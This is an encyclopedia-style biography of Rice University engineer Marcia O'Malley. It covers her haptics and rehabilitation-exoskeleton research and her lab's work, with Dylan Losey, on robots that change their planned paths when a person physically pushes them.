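# Marcia O'Malley: haptics, rehabilitation robots and learning from physical corrections

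## Education, career at Rice University and field of research

Marcia K. O'Malley is an American mechanical engineer at Rice University in Houston, Texas. She builds and studies robots that people touch, wear or guide by hand, and she directs Rice's Mechatronics and Haptic Interfaces (MAHI) Lab. (Mechatronics is the joint design of mechanical parts, electronics and computer control.) Much of her work is on rehabilitation machines that help people move their arms and hands after a stroke or spinal cord injury. With students and collaborators, she has also studied the more general problem of how a robot should respond when a person pushes it. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and works against it. O'Malley and her colleagues came to use it as information, first about where the robot should go and later about what the person wants.

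### Training in haptics

O'Malley earned a bachelor's degree at Purdue University in 1996, then a master's degree in 1999 and a doctorate in 2001 at Vanderbilt University, according to Rice University's official faculty list. All three were in mechanical engineering. Her entry in the researcher genealogy Academic Tree, *Marcia K. O'Malley*, lists Michael Goldfarb as her doctoral adviser and "Implications of machine design for the haptic display of detail" as her thesis. These two details are a little less certain than the degrees because users edit the site. She and Goldfarb later co-authored, with others, a 2021 retrospective on medical robotics in the journal *Science Robotics*.

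Haptics is technology that senses or produces touch and force. The haptic display in the thesis title is a machine that lets someone feel an object that exists only in a computer. The user holds a handle connected to motors. Sensors measure the handle's position, a computer calculates the force the virtual object would exert there, and the motors apply that force to the hand. This cycle typically repeats a thousand times a second. Hannaford and Okamura (2016) write in *Haptics* that the high rate keeps the sensation from feeling chopped into steps and makes the system more likely to stay stable.

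A haptic device can become unstable when it simulates a wall. If the virtual wall has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a handle pushed 2 millimetres into it should meet a force of 2 newtons. If the computer updates too slowly, the motors keep pushing for a moment after the hand has backed out. This adds energy that a real wall would not supply, and the virtual wall starts to buzz.

In a 2024 lecture, *Wearable haptic devices and novel rendering paradigms for enabling touch-based interactions*, O'Malley described two principles behind believable touch feedback: moving through empty space has to feel free, and contact with a virtual object has to feel stiff. These demands conflict because larger motors and heavier links can make a virtual wall feel harder, but they also add weight and friction that the hand has to drag around when there is nothing to touch. O'Malley's thesis on machine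 design and the display of fine detail dealt with trade-offs of this kind, and she was still working on them more than twenty years later.

### Rice University and the MAHI Lab

O'Malley joined Rice's mechanical engineering department in 2001, straight after her doctorate. She won two awards for young researchers, one from the US Office of Naval Research in 2004 and a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation in 2005. Her early grants, which Academic Tree also lists, covered several topics. One, from 2004, paid for a laboratory course built around the haptic paddle, a cheap one-handled device that Stanford engineers had developed for teaching. Students used it both as a real machine whose behaviour they could model and as a way to feel a simulated one. Another, from 2008, funded a study with Michael Byrne of how people acquire manual skills and why some improve steadily and others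 suddenly.

The MAHI Lab was running by about 2007, when a joint project with computer scientists at Rice aimed to develop controllers with machine-checkable proofs of physical safety. The plan was to test the project's methods on a remote-surgery system under development there. Wilson (2018), in *People, papers and presentations*, described the lab's purpose as robotics for rehabilitation and for augmenting human performance. Kurp, in *Marcia O'Malley named AIMBE fellow*, listed its applications as rehabilitation, training and virtual reality, with physical human-robot interaction as the common subject. The devices range from robotic exoskeletons worn on the arm to small wearables that press or vibrate against the skin.

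O'Malley's lab uses psychophysical studies, a method from psychology for measuring how people perceive physical stimuli. According to her profile at the Gulf Coast Consortia, a network of research institutions around Houston, her group uses these studies to find out how touch cues affect the way people adapt their movements, learn a skill or regain coordination. Even a force that a motor produces exactly as designed is useless as a cue if the wearer can't tell it from another.

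Developing rehabilitation robots requires patients and clinicians, which makes Houston's hospitals important to O'Malley's work. According to an undated biography from the Hamlyn Symposium, a meeting on medical robotics, written some time after 2014, she was director of rehabilitation engineering at TIRR Memorial Hermann, a rehabilitation hospital in the city. At the time, she was also an adjunct associate professor in the rehabilitation departments of Baylor's and the University of Texas's medical schools in Houston, and had co-founded Houston Medical Robotics. These posts may have changed since. From 2017 to 2021 she advised Rice's provost on health research and education, which Kurp describes as building collaborations between Rice faculty and the Texas Medical Center.

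O'Malley directed her department's graduate studies from 2016 to 2020. Kurp reports that by the end of that term the department had more doctoral students from underrepresented minorities than any other engineering department at Rice. In 2018 Drexel University chose her as one of 18 fellows in a year-long programme that prepares senior women in engineering and science for leadership posts. Rice made her associate dean for research and innovation in its engineering school in 2021, and she became chair of mechanical engineering on July 1, 2023. She was still chair in March 2026, when Rice University's *5 Rice researchers elected AAAS fellows* appeared.

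In 2018 O'Malley was the Stanley C. Moore Professor of Mechanical Engineering at Rice University. By early 2022 she was the Thomas Michael Panos Family Professor, the title she now holds. Her appointment also covers computer science and electrical and computer engineering.

### Honours

Five professional bodies have made O'Malley a fellow. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) did so in 2014. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) announced her fellowship in 2019, for contributions to rehabilitation robotics and haptic systems. The American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE) made her a fellow in 2022 for "outstanding contributions to rehabilitation robotics, haptics and robotic surgery" (*Marcia O'Malley, Ph.D*, 2022). The International Academy of Medical and Biological Engineering (IAMBE) did so in 2025 for outstanding contributions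 to the profession. In 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected her for the design and control of wearable and assistive robots and haptic feedback systems, for applying them to human performance, and for professional leadership. "Leadership" presumably refers to work such as her editorial posts at IEEE's main robotics conference and its haptics journal, and her chairing of an ASME task force on robotics policy.

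ASME's Dynamic Systems and Controls Division chose O'Malley as its Nyquist Lecturer for 2020. Two years later, an international robotics conference in Kyoto honoured her as one of 35 women in the field, as Li (2022) reported in *Two Rice professors among top 35 women in robotics*.

In September 2025, O'Malley won the Grand Nagamori Award from the Nagamori Foundation, a Japanese body that promotes research on motors and actuators. The review committee chose her for the top prize after hearing talks in Kyoto from that year's six prizewinners. According to the foundation's *The Eleventh Nagamori Awards Ceremony was Held Successfully*, she was chosen for her design of exoskeleton robots and her use of shared control algorithms to assist upper-limb movements. In her comment on the award, O'Malley named similar work as her group's most significant contributions: motorized exoskeletons with several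 joints, and controllers that combine a robot with functional electrical stimulation, which uses small currents to make paralysed muscles contract.

O'Malley's award citations are decent evidence that colleagues know her for rehabilitation robots and haptics. None of them mentions robots that learn from physical corrections, research that grew out of her student Dylan Losey's doctoral work. Award citations are short and generous, so they give little evidence of how well a device works.

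O'Malley has twice won Rice's George R. Brown Award for Superior Teaching, first in 2008. In 2026 she received the Provost's Award for Outstanding Doctoral Adviser. According to Rice University's *Faculty, staff, students honored for excellence in teaching, mentoring, service*, the university considers doctoral students who finished within the past ten years for this award, and gives particular weight to their career paths and to the adviser's influence on them and on the wider programme.

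### Forces between a person and a robot

Physical human-robot interaction (pHRI) is contact in which a person and a robot exert forces on each other. Most factory robots work behind fences that prevent it, but a patient's arm and the exoskeleton around it constantly move each other. This makes the exoskeleton harder to engineer, because the patient can stiffen or relax a muscle at any moment, and a controller that works well with a relaxed arm may work poorly with a tense one.

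O'Malley's 2005 CAREER project was about shared control, in which a person and a robot can both move the same object and someone has to decide how much each contributes. Its goal was to use haptic devices to pass on skills and help patients recover movement. She planned to study two arrangements on a test-bed of two commercial haptic devices with force sensors. In the first, the robot is the expert and the person is the novice or patient. In the second, the robot sits between two people, such as a therapist and a patient, who each hold a device, and the controller determines what each person feels of the other.

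The difficulty in both cases is how much help to give. A robot that supplies all the force will move a patient's arm perfectly through an exercise while the patient does nothing, and a later grant application from O'Malley and her clinical partners cited evidence that intense practice and continual challenge lead to better recovery. But a weak patient may not be able to complete the movement without help, so the robot has to guide the arm and yield to it at the same time.

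Impedance control is a standard way of doing this. The robot has a desired trajectory, which is the path over time that it plans to follow, and the controller makes it behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the moving point where it is supposed to be:

force = K × (desired position − actual position) + B × (desired velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, in newtons per metre. B is the damping, which opposes any difference between the planned and actual speed and keeps the robot from bouncing. If a robot at rest has a stiffness of 100 N/m and someone holds it 5 centimetres off its desired position, it pushes back with 100 × 0.05 = 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. The damping term is zero because nothing is moving. A higher K keeps the robot closer to its desired position, so at 1,000 N/m the same 5-newton push would shift it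 by only 5 millimetres.

Now the person lets go. The spring is still stretched by 5 centimetres, and no hand is holding it, so the robot accelerates back. If it moves like a mass m, with its own weight and friction cancelled out by the motors, its distance e from the desired position obeys

m × (acceleration of e) + B × (velocity of e) + K × e = force from the person

When the right-hand side is zero and m, B and K are positive, every solution of this equation approaches e = 0. For a mass of 1 kilogram and a damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, just enough to prevent overshoot, the 5-centimetre gap falls to about 2 centimetres after a fifth of a second and about 2 millimetres after half a second.

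The same equation holds when the desired position moves at a steady speed, with e as the gap between the robot's actual position and its desired position at that moment. After a push, the robot returns to wherever the desired position has moved, which may be some way from where the push began. The desired position also keeps moving while the person resists. If it moves at 10 centimetres a second and someone holds this robot still, after one second the spring pulls with 10 newtons and the damper adds 2, and the pull keeps growing.

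A softer spring makes the robot easier to push aside and gentler on the way back, but any K above zero eventually returns it to the old path, because the person's force doesn't affect the desired trajectory. At K = 0, the robot no longer guides anyone. A fixed trajectory is often good for a stroke patient practising a movement that a therapist chose, since a stray motion shouldn't change the exercise. It is a nuisance for someone who pushes a robot arm away from an obstacle that its planner missed, because they have to hold the arm off for as long as the planned path runs through the obstacle, and do so again each time the robot repeats the path.

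## Haptic devices and rehabilitation robots at the MAHI Lab

A therapy robot that both guides a patient's arm and yields to it needs an estimate of what the patient is trying to do and a rule for how much to help. *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), on which O'Malley is last author, treats this as a problem common to robots that share a physical task with a person. The review divides the problem into intent detection (working out what the person is trying to do), arbitration (settling how much control each side has) and feedback (telling the person, often by touch, about the task and the robot's plans).

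One of the review's examples is a person and a robot carrying a bulky table. Force sensors measure how the person pushes, and a mathematical model of the task uses the readings to estimate what the person intends. A number in the controller sets how much the person and the robot each lead. The person feels the robot's contribution through the table.

Arbitration can't always work by averaging. Powell's 2010 master's thesis, *Implementation and Analysis of Shared-Control Guidance Paradigms for Improved Robot-Mediated Training*, which O'Malley supervised, quotes an example from the researchers Reed and Peshkin. If two pilots see an obstacle and one steers left while the other steers right, a control system that averages their commands will fly the aircraft straight into it.

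The right division also depends on the robot's purpose. A prosthetic hand replaces a lost ability, so it should work as part of the body for as long as the person wears it, while a therapy robot has to leave the patient able to move without it. These questions concern the design of particular machines, and O'Malley appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or governance.

### Exoskeletons that assist as needed

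The lab built its first wrist exoskeleton, the RiceWrist, for stroke therapy (O'Malley, Sledd and colleagues, 2006, *The RiceWrist*). It turns the forearm palm up and palm down, bends the wrist forward and back, and tilts it from side to side. In *Design and validation of the RiceWrist-S exoskeleton for robotic rehabilitation*, Pehlivan, Sergi and colleagues (2014) presented a version for people with incomplete spinal cord injury, in whom some nerve pathways past the injury still work. The team later redesigned it to move further and push harder, according to the project report *Design and Development of a Cybernetic Rehabilitative Hand-Wrist Exoskeleton*.

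The MAHI Exo-II adds a motorised elbow to the RiceWrist mechanism. The patient sits with one arm in the device and grips a handle, or has the hand strapped to it if the grip is too weak. Electric motors drive the joints through cables. With the motors off, the device moves easily enough for a therapist to measure how the patient moves without help.

Frullo, Elinger and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury*, programmed the Exo-II with an "assist-as-needed" controller, which tries to supply only the help that the patient lacks. It calculates the robot's force as

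F_r = Ĝ − F̂_p − K_D × r

Ĝ is the estimated force needed to hold the arm and device up against gravity, and F̂_p is the estimated force from the patient. If holding the elbow at some angle takes 5 newton-metres and the patient supplies 3, the first two terms make the robot supply the other 2. The controller estimates the missing force from the arm's movement, so if the arm keeps lagging at a particular angle, the estimate for that angle goes up. The controller keeps separate estimates for the two directions of movement, because a patient may be able to bend a joint much better than straighten it.

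The last term corrects whatever error remains. The quantity r combines the errors in speed and position:

r = (actual velocity − desired velocity) + Λ × (actual position − desired position)

Multiplying r by K_D gives the spring and damper of impedance control, with damping K_D and stiffness K_D × Λ. The difference is that K_D changes after each movement:

change in K_D = step size × (average error − r*) / (r* − r_min)

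Here r* is an error that the controller tolerates, since even healthy people never make the same movement twice in exactly the same way, and r_min is a smaller error that sets how steeply the gain changes. For turning the forearm, r* was 2.5% of the patient's range of motion and r_min was 0.3%. A patient with an average error of 1.4% gives (1.4 − 2.5) / (2.5 − 0.3) = −0.5, so K_D falls by half a step and the robot holds the arm less firmly next time. An error above 2.5% would raise it. (Frullo and colleagues state the direction the other way round in one sentence, but their equation and results fit only this reading.)

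The controller also adjusts the pace to the patient's effort, without changing the target position. Each movement starts with an allotted time, initially 2 seconds. When the patient gets ahead of the planned motion, the controller recalculates the rest of it and shortens the allotted time by 1%. If the patient can't get ahead, the controller adds 0.2 seconds for the next attempt. Because a stretched muscle springs back without any effort, the controller speeds up the exercise only after the patient has gotten ahead on both the outward and the return movement.

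Frullo and colleagues compared this controller with a simpler "subject-triggered" one, which holds the arm still until the patient pushes hard enough towards the target, then moves it there. The therapist raises the required force from session to session. Both groups had robotic therapy, so the trial tested whether continuous adaptation improved it.

The researchers screened 37 people and enrolled 17, all injured at least a year earlier. Three dropped out during therapy. The 14 who completed it had an average age of 53.5 and had lived with their injuries for an average of 16 years. Each had ten 90-minute sessions over three to four weeks. The main outcome was the Action Research Arm Test, in which a therapist scores 19 grasping, pinching and reaching tasks from 0 to 3. The scoring therapist didn't know which controller a patient had used.

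Neither group improved significantly on this test (p = 0.128), and the difference between the groups wasn't significant either. Two months after therapy, the assist-as-needed group had gained an average of 4.33 points and the other group about 1. For stroke patients, the smallest gain that clinicians consider meaningful is 5.7 points, and nobody has established a figure for spinal cord injury. Strength and sensation scores rose across the whole sample, but Frullo and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of outcomes they tested.

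The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Frullo and colleagues had calculated that they needed 20 people to finish for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the controllers, but missed follow-up visits left only 13 for the main clinical analysis.

The exoskeleton's own measurements were more encouraging. Before each session, patients moved the unpowered device by themselves while its sensors recorded the motion. Smoothness and speed tended to improve over the ten sessions. In the side-to-side wrist movement, only the assist-as-needed group improved significantly, and it did so on all three measures. In eight cases, a patient who at first couldn't complete the test movement at a joint became able to. The average trend in the assist-as-needed group was significantly upward for all 12 combinations of joint and measure, compared with five of 12 in the other group.

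These trends are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers fitted them to group averages, which hides how much individual patients differed. Patients also took the movement tests on the device they trained with, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the machine. The two groups used separate exoskeletons that recorded motion at different rates, although the researchers adjusted their filtering to compensate.

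The trial gives good evidence that the controller adapts to patients as designed. Over the sessions, the controller reduced K_D in all three wrist movements and cut the time allotted to elbow movements by about a tenth of a second per session. It is still unknown whether this adaptation helps patients use their arms better. In 2025, another group reported a 20-person pilot trial in *Effects of Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation After Spinal Cord Injury* and still described the evidence on technology-assisted arm therapy after such injuries as scarce.

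### Haptic guidance and dependence

Too much help can also be a problem for a healthy person learning a skill. Powell gives several reasons why a robot might fail to teach a movement by pushing the learner's hand through it. The learner may let the robot do the work. They also make fewer errors, and people learn movements partly by correcting errors. The guidance also changes how the task feels. Suppose someone is learning to lift a virtual egg without crushing it. If the robot pushes their fingers towards the correct grip, they feel that push mixed with the resistance of the egg, so they don't learn what the egg feels like by itself.

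Powell tested ways of separating the two forces. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, practised with a force-feedback joystick. In the main task, they moved a pointer connected by a virtual spring to a 5-kilogram virtual mass and tried to swing the mass back and forth between two targets. The best strategy was to move the pointer at the system's natural frequency, about 0.71 cycles a second, which gives roughly 28 hits in a 20-second trial. During training, a virtual expert made this movement on the screen and shared control of the mass. Between training blocks, participants did the task alone.

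One group saw the expert but felt no guidance. Powell called this the control condition, and it was the closest in the experiment to ordinary practice. The table compares the other groups' average number of hits with the control group's. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Guidance during training | How it worked | Hits when working alone | Hits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
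| Combined | One joystick added the guidance force to the task's own forces | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Pulsed | Brief nudges towards the expert's position, twice a second | −6.0* | −3.9* |
| Two joysticks | A second joystick moved the other hand along the expert's path | −4.9* | −3.8* |
| Disturbance | Random forces made the task harder | −1.2 | −4.0* |

No form of guidance beat practice when participants worked alone. The pulses and the second joystick, which Powell had designed to prevent dependence, did worst. Participants found both hard to understand, and many in the pulsed group complained about the constant nudging. Some may have been swinging the mass well but slightly out of step with the expert, in which case the pulses would have kept interrupting a good movement. In a second task, tracing shapes such as a circle or a square, Powell found no significant differences between the groups.

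Powell concluded that any interference with a task, even interference that makes it harder, can impair learning, but the results don't quite establish that. The table compares average scores, and Powell reports that people with a natural aptitude for the task were unevenly spread across the groups. When he instead estimated each person's improvement, the groups did not differ significantly. It is safer to conclude that guidance gave no advantage over practice in these two tasks.

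The evidence on dependence is also mixed. The combined-guidance group scored slightly above the practice group while the guidance was on and slightly below it when working alone. Dependence would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier experiments that Powell reviews provide stronger evidence of dependence. People given steady physical guidance often relied on it and learned no more than people who simply practised, except perhaps at the start of a hard task. One remedy is to withdraw the guidance gradually as the learner improves. Yanfang Li, O'Malley and others had found that this worked better than constant guidance in a target-hitting task.

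*The Task-Dependent Efficacy of Shared-Control Haptic Guidance Paradigms* (Powell and O'Malley, 2012) apparently reports the same 50-person experiment as the thesis but draws a more moderate conclusion. It argues that guidance has to suit the dynamics of the task to train people well without overloading them. That fits the difference between the two tasks, though two tasks are too few to predict which kind of guidance would suit a third.

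### Touch as a channel of information

A robot can also use touch to give people feedback on their performance while leaving the movement to them. A small vibration on the skin doesn't push the hand, so it largely avoids the mixing of forces in the egg example. O'Malley and the psychologist Michael Byrne applied this idea to training for endovascular surgery, in which surgeons steer wires and catheters through blood vessels. Trainees usually practise on physical models or simulators while an expert judges their skill by eye. O'Malley and her collaborators had already found that more expert surgeons move the tip of the instrument more smoothly, so the researchers could measure smoothness and report it to a trainee during the procedure.

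They first tried the cues on mirror tracing, where a person traces a shape while seeing their hand reversed. The task is awkward for almost everyone, and it doesn't require recruiting surgeons. A device gave people simple vibration cues about their performance at timed intervals. Byrne and O'Malley (2020) report in *Guiding with touch* that cues based on smoothness made people more accurate than cues based on position, without slowing them down. Mirror tracing is very different from surgery, though, and in February 2020 the team was still planning to apply the method to surgical platforms in the project's final year.

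Touch cues can also stand in for forces that a wearable device is too small to produce. A bracelet, for example, can't stop a finger in mid-air when it reaches a virtual button. In a 2024 lecture, O'Malley described a workaround using Tasbi, a bracelet that squeezes the wrist and vibrates. The wearer feels the contact at the wrist while the virtual-reality display creates a visual illusion about the hand's position. This works because people tend to trust their eyes over their sense of where their limbs are. Powell notes that a virtual surface seems stiffer to people who don't see themselves sink into it. With squeeze, vibration and the visual illusion combined, users could reliably distinguish virtual buttons of different stiffness while keeping their hands free.

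A device that produces more kinds of sensation can send more complex messages. *Design and Psychophysical Evaluation of a Novel Wearable Upper-Arm Tactile Display Device* describes MISSIVE, a wearable by Dunkelberger and colleagues that can vibrate, squeeze and stretch the skin sideways at the same time. Many wearables need bulky external equipment to produce complicated cues. To avoid this, the labs of O'Malley and Daniel Preston, who works on soft robotics at Rice, built a textile device in a 2023 study led by their doctoral student Barclay Jumet. One use is giving directions through the skin, as the title of Rice University's *Smart fabrics' informed touch can tell you where to go* suggests.

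O'Malley, Preston and others reviewed the field in *Wearable multi-sensory haptic devices* (Fleck, Zook and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*. One difficulty they discuss is masking, in which one cue makes another harder to feel. For example, a squeeze and a vibration that are each obvious alone may be hard to tell apart when they arrive together. Sensitivity also varies widely between people and between parts of the body, so a signal that works on one person's wrist may not work on another's upper arm. How a device is mounted on the body is another problem for designers.

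## Letting a push change the robot's planned path

A machine can convey information to a person through vibrations and squeezes on the skin, and a person can convey information to a robot by pushing it. But a robot under impedance control gives way to the push and then returns to its old path. Much of the lab's work on making a push change that path came from Dylan Losey, who joined as a doctoral student in 2014 after a mechanical engineering degree at Vanderbilt.

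Some of Losey's early research was about making robots yield safely when pushed. *A Time-Domain Approach to Control of Series Elastic Actuators* (Losey, Erwin and colleagues, 2016, with O'Malley as last author) studied motors that drive a joint through a spring. The spring softens sudden collisions, and the amount it stretches shows how much torque is passing through the joint. But such a joint usually can't imitate anything stiffer than its own spring without risking instability. The team's controller tracks the energy flowing in and out of the joint, which lets it imitate higher stiffnesses for short periods. This makes a robot safer and more pleasant to push, but a push still doesn't change where the robot goes next.

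Losey and O'Malley let the push change the plan as well in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017; printed in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2018). A trajectory deformation is a smooth change that the person's force makes to the upcoming part of the desired trajectory.

Other researchers had built robots that follow a person's lead, but the person has to guide them the whole way. Under shared control, a robot can do more of the work and adjust how firmly it holds to its path, but in the designs Losey and O'Malley reviewed, a push couldn't change the path. They wanted a robot that would take a detour when pushed and then carry on by itself.

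### From a force to a new path

The method works on a window covering the next τ seconds of the desired trajectory. The computer represents this window as waypoints spaced δ seconds apart. If τ is 1 second and δ is 0.01 seconds, the window has 101 waypoints.

The algorithm needs the force the person will apply throughout the window, but it only has the current force. Losey and O'Malley assume that this force will continue. This assumption is crude, but they cite experiments by Chipalkatty and colleagues in which simple predictions of a person's input worked better than complex ones, and users preferred the simple ones.

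The next step is to choose how far to shift each waypoint. For movement in one direction, the algorithm looks for the shifts with the lowest cost:

cost = −force × (sum of the shifts) + (1 / 2α) × (jerkiness of the shifts)

The first term falls as the waypoints move further in the direction of the push. The second rises as the change becomes less smooth, which the algorithm measures by adding up the squared jerks along the window. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the lowest-cost path would move without limit in the direction of the push. Losey and O'Malley chose jerk because a well-supported model of human reaching holds that the hand moves with as little jerk as possible, so a low-jerk detour should feel natural.

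The one restriction is that the first two and last two waypoints can't move. The force from an impedance controller depends on the desired position and velocity, so the person would feel a jolt if either changed suddenly. Fixing the waypoint at each end keeps the position continuous, and fixing its neighbour as well keeps the velocity continuous, because the computer calculates velocity from the distance between neighbouring waypoints.

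Minimising the cost under this restriction gives a short formula:

new path = old path + μ × δ × H × force

H is a list of numbers, one for each waypoint, that describes the shape of the detour. The numbers are zero at both ends and rise smoothly to about 1.7 in the middle. They depend only on the number of waypoints, so the computer can calculate them before the task begins. The constant μ, which replaces α, sets how much a given push changes the path. The factor δ keeps the total change about the same however often the computer updates the path.

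Suppose μ is 0.1 metres per newton-second, δ is 0.01 seconds, and someone pushes with 10 newtons. A waypoint where H is 1.5 moves by 0.1 × 0.01 × 1.5 × 10 = 0.015 metres, or 1.5 centimetres. A hundredth of a second later, the algorithm moves the window forward by one waypoint and repeats the calculation with the latest force. If the person keeps pushing for a tenth of a second, about ten of these shifts add up. A less pliable robot would need a much smaller μ.

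The impedance controller runs throughout, so the person still feels a spring, but the spring now pulls towards a path that is moving in the direction of the push. When the person lets go, the algorithm stops changing the path, and the robot is back on its original path within τ seconds.

Losey and O'Malley simulated the method to learn how designers should set it up. A longer window made the detour larger as well as longer, so a designer who raises τ should lower μ to compensate. They recommend starting with both values near zero and raising them until the robot responds as desired. The calculation is fast enough to do this tuning on a working robot. Even with 5,001 waypoints, the simulation ran ten times faster than real time on a laptop. A robot that moves in several directions runs the same calculation separately for each.

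### The OpenWrist experiment

Ten Rice students tried the method on the OpenWrist, an exoskeleton the lab had developed for wrist rehabilitation. They moved a ring around a computer screen by bending the wrist forward and back and tilting it from side to side. The robot's desired trajectory was a circle that took about 6.3 seconds to complete. Two virtual obstacles lay on the circle, and the robot's plan did not account for them, so the students had to steer the ring around the obstacles and otherwise keep it on the circle.

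Each student used both plain impedance control and impedance control with deformation, and the researchers varied which came first. With each controller, the students practised for 50 laps and then did 15 more, of which the last ten counted. The spring and damper settings were the same for both. For the deformation, Losey and O'Malley used a window of 1.25 seconds and chose μ in preliminary tests, raising it until the robot behaved noticeably differently than it did under impedance control alone.

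| Average per lap | Impedance control | With deformation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque applied by the student | 4.64 | 2.25 | < 0.001 |
| Time spent pushing harder than 0.5 newton-metres | 57.9% | 20.8% | < 0.001 |
| Smoothness (closer to zero is smoother) | −2.91 | −2.66 | 0.027 |
| Time touching an obstacle | 0.71% | 1.41% | 0.260 |
| Tracking error away from the obstacles | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.073 |

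(The formulas for torque and tracking error add up the values over time, so these two rows are useful for comparing the controllers but don't give the torque or error at a typical moment.)

The reduction in effort was large and consistent across the students, who applied about half as much torque and pushed for about a fifth of the lap instead of well over half. The improvement in smoothness is less certain, because the researchers tested five measures without correcting for multiple comparisons.

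Losey and O'Malley conclude that deformation did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which is a little generous. Both accuracy measures got worse, and a test with ten people can easily miss a real difference. Still, any loss was probably small in practice, since time in contact with an obstacle rose from about 0.04 to 0.09 seconds a lap.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from changing the plan and how much from making the robot softer overall, because deformation lets the robot yield in a second way besides the spring. After hearing the students' informal comments, Losey and O'Malley recommended using a stiffer spring with deformation. They did not test a softer spring without deformation. A softer spring would also have reduced the effort of steering around the obstacles, but it would have held the robot to the circle less firmly elsewhere.

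### Timing, accidents and lasting changes

A push can change the robot's planned path but not how long the whole task takes. A person can slow the robot briefly, but it then has to speed up to finish on schedule. This is a problem if the robot is taking the right route too fast.

Accidental contact is also a problem, because a bump from an elbow produces a force like a deliberate push. Losey and O'Malley recommend filtering the force, and in the experiment they smoothed the signal and ignored anything below a minimum. Later systems use similar safeguards. In *MOMO* (2026), a system for teaching robots by touch, speech and a graphical interface, a push changes the path only after the person has put in enough energy to raise an "intention index" above a threshold. A threshold removes light knocks, but it can't distinguish a hard accidental shove from a deliberate one, and setting it too high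 makes the robot ignore gentle corrections.

*Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) applied a closely related idea to a seven-joint arm in a computer-disassembly task. The system responds only when its measure of contact stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. A brief push then bends the path smoothly, with the bend fading out before the goal, and a harder push bends a longer stretch. In one demonstration, the operator pushed hard enough to send the arm further than necessary around a computer case, then had to push it down to bring it back sooner. The researchers still set the arm's sensitivity by hand and want future versions to learn what suits each user.

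A new path may also hit an obstacle already included in the robot's plan or exceed the robot's joint limits. Losey and O'Malley's simplest solution is to check each deformation and keep the previous path if the new one violates a constraint. These checks take time, so the robot may have to update its path less often.

The return to the old path is useful when a person wants a single detour, but a drawback when the whole path is wrong. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) compared three ways of responding to a push, with 12 people using the OpenWrist. A shared controller let the person take over without changing the planned path. A local controller deformed the next part of the path. A whole-path controller described the entire movement with a few numbers and used each push to adjust them. For a stirring motion,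 these numbers could include the radius and centre of the circle, so one push could change every lap that followed.

When the robot had the wrong path, people spent less time correcting it with the whole-path controller than with the other two, and it moved more smoothly. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant corrections took less effort, participants gave the whole-path controller 5.1, the shared controller 4.9 and the local controller 1.4.

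That score seems at odds with the first experiment, in which deformation halved the effort, but the two experiments made different comparisons. In 2017, the students had to make two short detours from an otherwise correct circle, and the alternative to deformation was a fairly stiff spring. In 2019, the local controller kept returning to a path that people were trying to replace, while the shared controller gave way as soon as they pushed. Deformation therefore seems good for handling an occasional obstacle but poor for teaching a robot a new movement. Repetition could help, since a robot can store local changes and replay them the next time it does the task.

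Timing remained difficult to correct even with the whole-path controller, which could in principle adjust it. In one task, the robot had the right path but the wrong timing, and participants had to keep speeding it up and slowing it down. One participant said that changing the robot's speed was hard but changing its trajectory was much easier.

Deformation also changes the path without the robot learning why the person pushed. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm closer to a table because the arm is carrying something breakable. The algorithm lowers that stretch of the path, but at a second table the arm travels as high as before. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to explain the advantage of learning what matters to the person. After a correction at one table, a robot that learns this also moves closer to the next one.

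Losey and O'Malley noted that the person's force in their 2017 method plays the same role as the downhill slope of a cost function in some motion-planning algorithms. The cost function scores how bad a path is, and the slope shows which way to move to improve it. A push therefore shows how to improve the path, even though the robot has no access to the person's own cost function. As future work, they proposed estimating that function from the pushes and replanning the whole path to suit it. They expected this to require fewer pushes, but thought that deforming the path might be faster and more intuitive.

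### From Rice to Berkeley

Losey worked on this problem from May to August 2017 as a visiting scholar in the computer scientist Anca Dragan's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. He and the doctoral student Andrea Bajcsy helped develop a method and tested it on a robot arm carrying a coffee cup. Trajectory deformation became one step in the method, according to Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018). The robot used the deformation to estimate, from a brief push, the whole path the person would have preferred, then compared that path with its own. Losey finished at Rice in 2018, moved to Stanford for postdoctoral research, and has been at Virginia Tech since 2020, according to Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey*.

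Rice publicised both projects in December 2017. Its release, which Phys.org carried as *Engineers refine method to instruct robots to collaborate through demonstration*, compares the Rice algorithm to a GPS system that finds a new route after a driver misses a turn. The comparison fits the Berkeley method better than trajectory deformation, which makes a detour and then rejoins the old route. The release also says the students trained the OpenWrist to learn new trajectories, but each lap started again from the original circle, and after more than 50 laps of practice the students were still pushing the robot about a fifth of the time.

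In the release, Losey describes the "paradigm shift" as treating the person as someone with a reason for pushing, instead of as a random disturbance. O'Malley notes that robots already vacuum floors and mow lawns. She says she already talks to Alexa in her kitchen and sees no reason not to work hands-on with machines too. She also says much of her lab's research is "about making human-robot interactions safe", meaning this kind of physical collaboration.

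## Learning what a person wants from physical corrections

Trajectory deformation does not account for why a person pushes the robot, so Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan wanted the robot to infer the reason. The robot would represent it as numbers for how much each aspect of the task matters to the person.

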